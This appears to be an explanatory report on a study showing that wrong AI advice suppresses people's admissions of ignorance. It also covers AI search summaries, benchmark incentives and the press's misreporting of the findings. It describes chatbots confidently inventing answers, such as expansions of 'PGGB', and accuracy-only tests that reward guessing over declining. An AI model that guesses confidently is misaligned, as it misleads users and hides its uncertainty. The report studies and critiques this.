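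Among workers aged 18 to 29, 71% said that admitting uncertainty now feels riskier, compared with 44% of those aged 45 and older. In *Increased AI usage is making younger workers more afraid*, Cawley (2026) blames growing AI use for such fears. An age gap in a single survey can't establish that, because people who are new to a job have always had more to prove. Harjinder Gill, a psychologist at the University of Guelph, told Canadian HR Reporter that experienced workers can see where an AI may be misleading them, while newcomers might not. Younger workers may therefore have the greatest need to check with a colleague and also be the most reluctant to do so.

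Other surveys found similar worries. TechRadar's *Workers are worried AI will expose they don't know how* covered an August survey in which 69% of adults were concerned that AI would highlight parts of their role they don't understand. *Millions of employees are 'faking it' at work under AI pressure* (Tilo, 2026) covered a report in early November that found employees exaggerating their skills and knowledge.

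None of these figures shows that workers say "I don't know" less often than they used to. Showing that would require a record of what people said at work before and after they had AI, or a comparison between similar workers with and without it. People were already bluffing in meetings long before chatbots existed, and there is no earlier figure to compare with the 37%.

The surveys may also describe a different problem from the one in the film experiments. Workers who pretend to know something are aware that they don't know it. In Study 2, people who had the AI's wrong answers were mostly confident in them, and someone who feels sure of a wrong answer would not report pretending to know it.

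This makes it hard to interpret a survey of 2,037 US workers for the software company WalkMe, in which fewer people than before admitted faking knowledge of AI in meetings (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Workers are lying less about AI*). WalkMe's chief executive, Dan Adika, suggested that the change reflected unearned confidence instead of progress. He may be right, but workers who had learned to use AI well would have given the same answers as workers who only thought they had.

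### Trust in AI and effort spent on thinking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week, and collected 936 examples of particular tasks they had used it for. They presented the results in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* at CHI 2025, a conference on how people use computers. People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Participants also said their thinking had shifted toward checking information, fitting the AI's output into their work and overseeing the task.

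The link between trust and effort fits the film experiments, in which people with AI advice were confident and seldom withheld an answer. But Lee and colleagues did not assign anyone to trust the AI more or less, and people may trust it most on easy tasks, which need little thought anyway. Participants also judged their own thinking, and a person who does not notice that an answer needs checking may not report skipping a check.

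More recently, the software company GoTo and the research agency Workplace Intelligence surveyed 2,500 knowledge workers and IT managers, and half admitted to being over-reliant on AI, Fortune (2026) reports. Among Gen Z workers, the figure was 62%. "Over-reliant" has no fixed meaning here, so one person might mean that they no longer check the AI's work and another that they would be slower without it. Still, unlike the participants in the film experiments, many of these workers seem to doubt how they use AI, even if they keep using it that way.

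### Wrong answers in ordinary use

In Study 4, unrequested advice reduced "I don't know" answers about as much as requested advice did. The closest everyday equivalent is the AI summary that appears, unrequested, at the top of a page of search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that Google showed one for 13.7% of 55,393 trending searches, but for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions.

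In the tests that Webb describes, about 9% of these summaries gave a wrong answer in early 2026. If that rate held for every question typed into Google, about one question in 17 would bring up a wrong summary. That estimate is probably too high for ordinary searches, because the tests used obscure facts from SimpleQA. The Decoder points out that the study doesn't address whether people would have got better answers from ordinary search results, which contain mistakes too.

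Many everyday requests are for recommendations, which a trivia test doesn't cover. *1 in 9 businesses OpenAI recommended carried a wrong claim, audit finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the firm Empirank checked claims OpenAI's system made about 182 businesses it had recommended. Empirank found 24 incorrect claims, affecting about one business in nine. Another 479 claims remained unconfirmed, so the real number of errors could be much higher. Customers choosing between the businesses would have had the same trouble confirming those claims.

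### How often people check

Summaries became more accurate between October 2025 and February 2026, but harder to check. The share of correct answers that could not be verified through the linked pages rose from 37% with Google's Gemini 2 model to 56% with Gemini 3, according to The Decoder.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that the cited pages failed to support only 11.0% of the claims, which seems a much better result. But a summary usually makes several claims, and one unsupported claim makes the whole summary unreliable. If a summary makes seven claims and each has an 89% chance of being supported, the chance that all seven are supported is 0.89⁷, or about 44%. That matches the share of correct answers that Oumi could verify with Gemini 3, so the two studies may agree, although they used different searches and methods.

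People rarely click on the links in AI search summaries. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a page of Google results included an AI summary, they clicked on a link in the summary in only 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* (Montti, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a study of more than 1,000 users of AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search.

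People who don't click may already know the answer or not care enough to check, so not clicking doesn't show that they believed the summary. But so few people open a cited page that hardly anyone will discover an error that way.

### Why models guess

A chatbot could spare people much of this checking by answering "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. It can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the chatbots answered "I don't know". ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek named a group-buying scheme.

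Kalai and colleagues, two of whom work at OpenAI, blame the tests that developers use to compare models, because most of these tests reward guessing. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both answer 60 correctly. On the other 40, one guesses and is right a quarter of the time, while the other replies "I don't know". The table shows their scores when a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses zero, one or three points.

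| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, no penalty | Score, errors cost 1 | Score, errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 | −20 |
| Declines when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

With no penalty for errors, the model that guesses scores ten points higher, although 30 of its answers are false. A developer choosing between the two models by accuracy would release the one that guesses. Penalties reverse the ranking. With penalties, the best confidence threshold for answering is the one that Koriat and Goldsmith's model gives for people. It is one half when an error loses one point, as in the film experiments, and three quarters when an error loses three.

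The usual scoring by accuracy can mislead. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini declined many more questions and made far fewer errors, yet Kalai and colleagues note that o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

They then tested a simple safeguard on four leading models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers and declined to respond if the two differed. This reduced the number of wrong answers, but it also removed some right ones, so every model's accuracy fell. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have a reason to leave the safeguard out.

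Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. With the rule stated, the models declined more questions as the penalty for errors rose, and the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. (With no penalty, they had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of declining.) The models still guessed too much. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine points, so they would have done better to decline every question. People with AI advice and money at stake made the same mistake in the film experiments.

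The paper makes a strong case that common tests reward guessing, but it is weaker evidence that the tests are the main reason chatbots guess. Customers may also prefer an assistant that always has an answer, and new scoring rules would not change that preference.

### What has changed since

Some tests now penalize wrong answers, and some new models decline to answer far more often. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and business, adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. It also reports a hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully right. In early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%.

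The published scores make it possible to work out roughly how two of the leading models responded to the questions, in percent.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or only partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model on the test, but when it didn't have the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one. Gemini 4 Carbon got fewer questions right but was wrong so rarely that it had the highest net score, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues would predict this difference between the two rankings.

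Gemini 4 Carbon also declines much more often than Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro, which declined only 2% of questions in Epoch AI's test. The tests differ, so the size of the change is uncertain, and the scores don't show whether Google was responding to the argument in *Nature*. But a model that frequently declines is now among the best available, so it is no longer safe to assume that a leading chatbot will always produce an answer.

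The people in the workplace surveys may not be using these models. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that 70% of employees who use AI at work use free public tools, while 42% use tools from their employer. Both models in the table ran at high settings, which take longer per question and cost more. A free chatbot may be less accurate, less likely to decline to answer, or both.

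### Everyday errors and the film experiments

Someone who always copied the advice in the film experiments would have been wrong about 90% of the time. Google's summaries were wrong about 9% of the time on SimpleQA, a tenth as often. An AI that made random errors at that lower rate would get at least five questions wrong in only about one of every 30,000 sets of six.

But AI errors cluster on facts that seldom appear in a model's training text. A person could get excellent answers about geography and cooking for months, then ask about a minor film or a small local business and get several wrong answers in a row. The film experiments reflect that last conversation much better than the months before it.

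Whether a 9% error rate is acceptable depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose a person copies 100 answers, of which 91 are right, and gains one point for each right answer. If they lose one point for each error, they finish with 82 points. If they lose ten, as they might on a question about medication, the errors take away 90 points and they finish with one. They could avoid that loss by saying "I don't know" instead of copying the nine wrong answers, but they would have to know which nine to doubt. An AI that expressed its own doubts could help, since people in earlier experiments were less confident in answers that began "I am not sure".

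## How the study was reported and received

News sites picked up the study on 19 July 2026, four days after its authors posted it. The British technology site The Register published an interview with Capraro that day under the headline "Using AI makes people less likely to admit they don't know something", and The Next Web ran its own story. TechRadar followed with an article that credited The Register and took its headline from a remark by Capraro: "For humans, the capacity to say, 'I don't know,' is very important". On 20 July, Tom's Guide published "I put ChatGPT to the test", in which a journalist tried out the chatbot after reading about the findings.

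Non-English outlets were also quick to cover the study. On 20 July, RedUSERS published *Con las IA es más difícil decir “no lo se”* (2026) ("With AIs it is harder to say 'I don't know'") in Spanish, and Hi-News.ru published *ИИ дает быстрый ответ, но забирает у нас одну важную привычку* (2026) ("AI gives a quick answer but takes away one important habit") in Russian. A Romanian opinion piece appeared on 29 July, and a Greek article covering several studies appeared on 13 September.

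The table compares four English-language reports and one database entry. The reports are from The Next Web, TechRadar, ProPakistani (*AI is Making People 3x More Stupid But 2x More Confident*) and nocode.tech (*AI Advice Made People 3x Less Accurate and 2x More Confident*). The nocode.tech report is an opinion piece for people who build software without writing code. The database entry, *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* (2026), is from a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries.

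| Report | Told readers the advice was wrong by design | Mixed figures from different experiments | A claim the paper doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Next Web | Yes | Yes | AI products never say "I don't know" |
| TechRadar | Yes | No | Only 3% of participants with AI would say "I don't know" |
| ProPakistani | Yes | Yes | AI is making people "3x more stupid" |
| nocode.tech | Yes | Yes | The habit of recognizing uncertainty doesn't return when money is at stake |
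| OECD | Only that it was "flawed" | Yes | The study was a case of harm to health |

### Wrong advice from one model

All four news and opinion pieces explained below the headline that the researchers wanted the advice to be wrong. This is the most important fact about the study's design.

Three of the four reports then stretched the point to cover AI in general. The Next Web wrote that "AI models typically fail" on the questions about film details, and ProPakistani and nocode.tech wrote much the same. But Marcoccia and colleagues state in their introduction that the leading chatbots they checked were frequently right on every question except the one about Monica's car. None of the four reports mentioned this, so a reader who uses ChatGPT could easily have concluded that its advice would have been just as bad.

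The Next Web and nocode.tech also reported that the researchers picked Step 3.5 Flash because it was bad at these questions. The paper's introduction supports this, but the only reason given in its methods section is that the model was easy to build into the survey.

The headlines were more misleading than the articles. The Next Web, ProPakistani and nocode.tech all blamed "AI" or "AI advice" for the drop in accuracy without mentioning that the advice was wrong. One extra word would have fixed this, as in the Hungarian site PCWPlus's headline about "wrong AI advice". In Digital Trends, *Study says relying on AI can turn doubt into false confidence* (Priyadarshini, 2026) also opens with a summary that refers to "incorrect AI advice".

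The paper's title is a little misleading. It says that AI advice suppresses "I don't know" *even when* the advice is wrong, which suggests that the researchers also tested good advice and found the same effect, but they didn't.

TechRadar opened its article by describing humans as struggling to compete with AI at critical thinking. The study did not compare humans with AI in this way, and humans would have outperformed the AI if it had.

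### A group that never existed

The Next Web, ProPakistani and nocode.tech all reported that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9% and confidence rose from 30 to 76. The first comparison comes from Study 1b, the second from Studies 2 to 4 combined and the third from Study 2. The OECD entry combined the same results, but reported only that confidence had "more than doubled".

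nocode.tech made the mistake most explicitly. It described a single control group that said "I don't know" 44% of the time, got 27% of questions right and had an average confidence of 30%. No group in the study produced those three numbers.

The merged figures describe an invented group of people without AI who seem noticeably better than any of the real groups at declining questions they would have got wrong. People who declined 44% of the questions and got 27% right would have answered the other 56%, and been right on nearly half of those (27 ÷ 56, or 48%). In Study 2, the only experiment that measured all three outcomes, people with neither advice nor stakes declined 17% of the questions and were right on a third of those they answered.

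The error was easy to make because Marcoccia and colleagues put the accuracy and confidence figures in the same sentence of their discussion, though they marked the accuracy figures as "pooled". The reports dropped that word and added the 44% and the 3%. The Next Web, ProPakistani and nocode.tech made the same error about money, reporting that it raised "I don't know" responses from 3% to 8%, although the two figures come from different experiments.

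TechRadar avoided the problem by giving only the fall from 44% to 3%, both from Study 1b.

### Shares of answers and shares of people

TechRadar and nocode.tech both misread percentages of responses as percentages of people, though each participant gave six responses. TechRadar reported that only 3% of participants with AI were willing to say "I don't know", compared with 44% of participants without it. nocode.tech wrote of "three people out of a hundred".

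The difference can be large. If a few people with AI declined all six questions and everyone else in that group answered all six, 3% of the group said "I don't know" at least once. If nobody declined more than one question, the share was six times as high, about 18%. By the same reasoning, the share without AI was between 44% and 100%. TechRadar's figures are the lowest possible for both groups.

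nocode.tech treated earlier research the same way, writing that roughly 80% of people accept incorrect AI reasoning. In Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment, 80% was the share of wrong advice that people followed after asking for it. ProPakistani gave that figure correctly as a share of occasions, but attached it to all 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, when it comes from one of the three experiments.

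### Claims about what participants did and knew

Press reports stated one of the paper's claims more strongly than the paper did. Marcoccia and colleagues compared group averages and concluded that the advice "must have converted some would-be-correct responses into errors." The Next Web wrote that some participants who would have been right on their own asked the AI and became wrong. ProPakistani wrote that these participants "changed their answers after asking the AI". The researchers didn't record answers before the advice appeared, so the study can't show that anyone changed one.

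TechRadar added that participants "still seemed to acknowledge that AI could be wrong", because they followed it less when money was at stake. This is a fair guess about the people who overrode the advice, since they must have doubted it on at least some questions. As a description of participants in general, it is hard to reconcile with the confidence ratings in Study 2, which averaged about 74 among people who had both advice and money at stake. The researchers didn't ask participants how reliable they thought the AI was.

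TechRadar also called the payments an incentive "to be more honest". Participants earned money for right answers and lost money for wrong ones, so someone who believed a wrong answer from the AI and entered it would have been penalized without being dishonest.

Tom's Guide wrongly credited the study to Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, perhaps confusing it with the survey of knowledge workers by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, which did come from those institutions. It also reported that accuracy had "stagnated", when it had fallen by two-thirds. The trial with ChatGPT can illustrate the temptation to accept a fluent answer, but it covers one person's experience and has no comparison group.

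### From one survey to a lasting decline

The boldest claims in the coverage are about AI's effects on people over time. ProPakistani claimed in its headline that AI is making people more stupid, and TechRadar suggested in its own that AI may be harming critical thinking skills. Hi-News.ru wrote that the research showed that the more often people turn to AI, the less often they admit ignorance, and warned in a photo caption that chatbots could turn readers into overconfident fools.

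Each participant took one short survey. The researchers didn't test anyone's intelligence, follow anyone over time, or compare heavy users of AI with light ones. The study therefore provides no evidence that people who typed "a capuchin monkey" because a chatbot suggested it were less able to think afterwards.

Payments of 10 cents per question brought back some of the "I don't know" responses and some of the accuracy, which also counts against a lasting loss. nocode.tech concluded nearly the opposite, writing that the habit of recognizing uncertainty, "once lost, doesn't come back just because there's money on the line."

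In the Romanian opinion piece *Chatboturile AI au un efect periculos, dar pe care nici nu-l realizăm*, Dumitrescu (2026) presented the effect as a danger people don't notice. According to the headline, chatbots "no longer let us" say "I don't know". But participants could decline any question in every experiment, and the result is interesting almost entirely because they seldom did.

The press took some of this from the paper itself. Marcoccia and colleagues end their discussion by suggesting that people's readiness to admit ignorance could be "among the first casualties" of their dealings with AI, a line that TechRadar quoted. "Casualties" implies that the loss persists outside the survey, but the experiments didn't measure whether it does.

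TechRadar also went beyond the paper on remedies, reporting that the researchers call for more AI literacy and education. The researchers list AI literacy only as a direction for research, because they don't know whether teaching people how language models fail would lead them to say "I don't know" again.

### Capraro's concern about children

Capraro told reporters that people "became much worse" with the AI. The quotation omits that this was true of people who got bad advice.

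The Next Web reported that Capraro is particularly worried about children because they are growing up with AI systems before they have developed critical thinking skills. ProPakistani repeated the concern, and The Next Web linked it to Google's AI search summaries, which Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, had just called an "unacceptable risk" for students.

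No children took part in the experiments, because the researchers recruited everyone through Prolific, which admits only adults. The researchers don't mention children when they discuss the results. In Study 4, adults stopped saying "I don't know" even when they hadn't asked for the AI's answer, which is relevant to the worry about search summaries. Any claim that children would be more affected is a guess. Children have less knowledge to check an answer against, but adults who had never seen *Momo* also had no knowledge to check an answer about the turtle against.

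### The OECD's incident entry

The OECD's monitor gathers news articles about AI and sorts the events they describe into incidents, in which AI has caused harm, and hazards, in which it could cause harm. Its entry on the film study, dated 19 July, classifies the study as an incident and lists the type of harm as psychological, the people affected as consumers and the industry as education and training.

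The stated reason is that participants relied on the AI excessively and suffered "diminished critical thinking and cognitive harm", which the OECD entry lists as direct harm to health. This is hard to justify. The researchers recorded answers about films and ratings of confidence, but did not measure anyone's health. They also deliberately showed people wrong answers, and in four of the five experiments those answers were stored text, with no AI system running. "Hazard" would have fit better, because an experiment like this is evidence that similar advice could do harm elsewhere.

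An AI wrote both the summary and the reason, according to labels on the page, and the OECD warns readers not to report the monitor's contents as its official views. The entry therefore doesn't mean the OECD examined the study and found that it had harmed people. The entry also adds no independent evidence to the news stories and repeats their merged figures.

### Online discussion and outside comment

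The study also reached Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. nocode.tech reported that it climbed to number 30 there, with 323 points and 182 "largely horrified" comments. The writer who described the comments that way was alarmed too, and admitted to having shipped AI-assisted work without checking it.

That writer drew practical lessons for software builders, such as keeping a list of what they know they don't know and having something other than the original AI check its output. Most of this is sensible, especially for work that touches payments or private data, but the film experiments tested none of it. The writer's preferred remedy, software platforms with audit trails and compulsory human review, goes furthest beyond the evidence.

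Birchtree's blog post *Validate those AI answers, people* responded more calmly, calling the study interesting and important. The blogger added that AI models admit to not knowing things more often than they used to, though they still sometimes get things wrong. This corrects The Next Web's report, which ended by claiming that AI products are designed "never to say 'I don't know'" and that their users are learning to do the same. Some models were already declining to answer most of the questions on one factual test.

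PCWPlus noted that the paper was still awaiting peer review, but none of the four English-language reports in the table did, and none quoted a researcher from outside the team. Later coverage began to discuss the study alongside others. In *Πόσο δύσκολο είναι να πούμε απλά «δεν ξέρω» στην εποχή της AI*, published in HuffPost's Greek edition in September, Orfanidou (2026) wrote that people regard AI as more certain than a human being. That comparison must rest on other research, because the film experiments had no human adviser.
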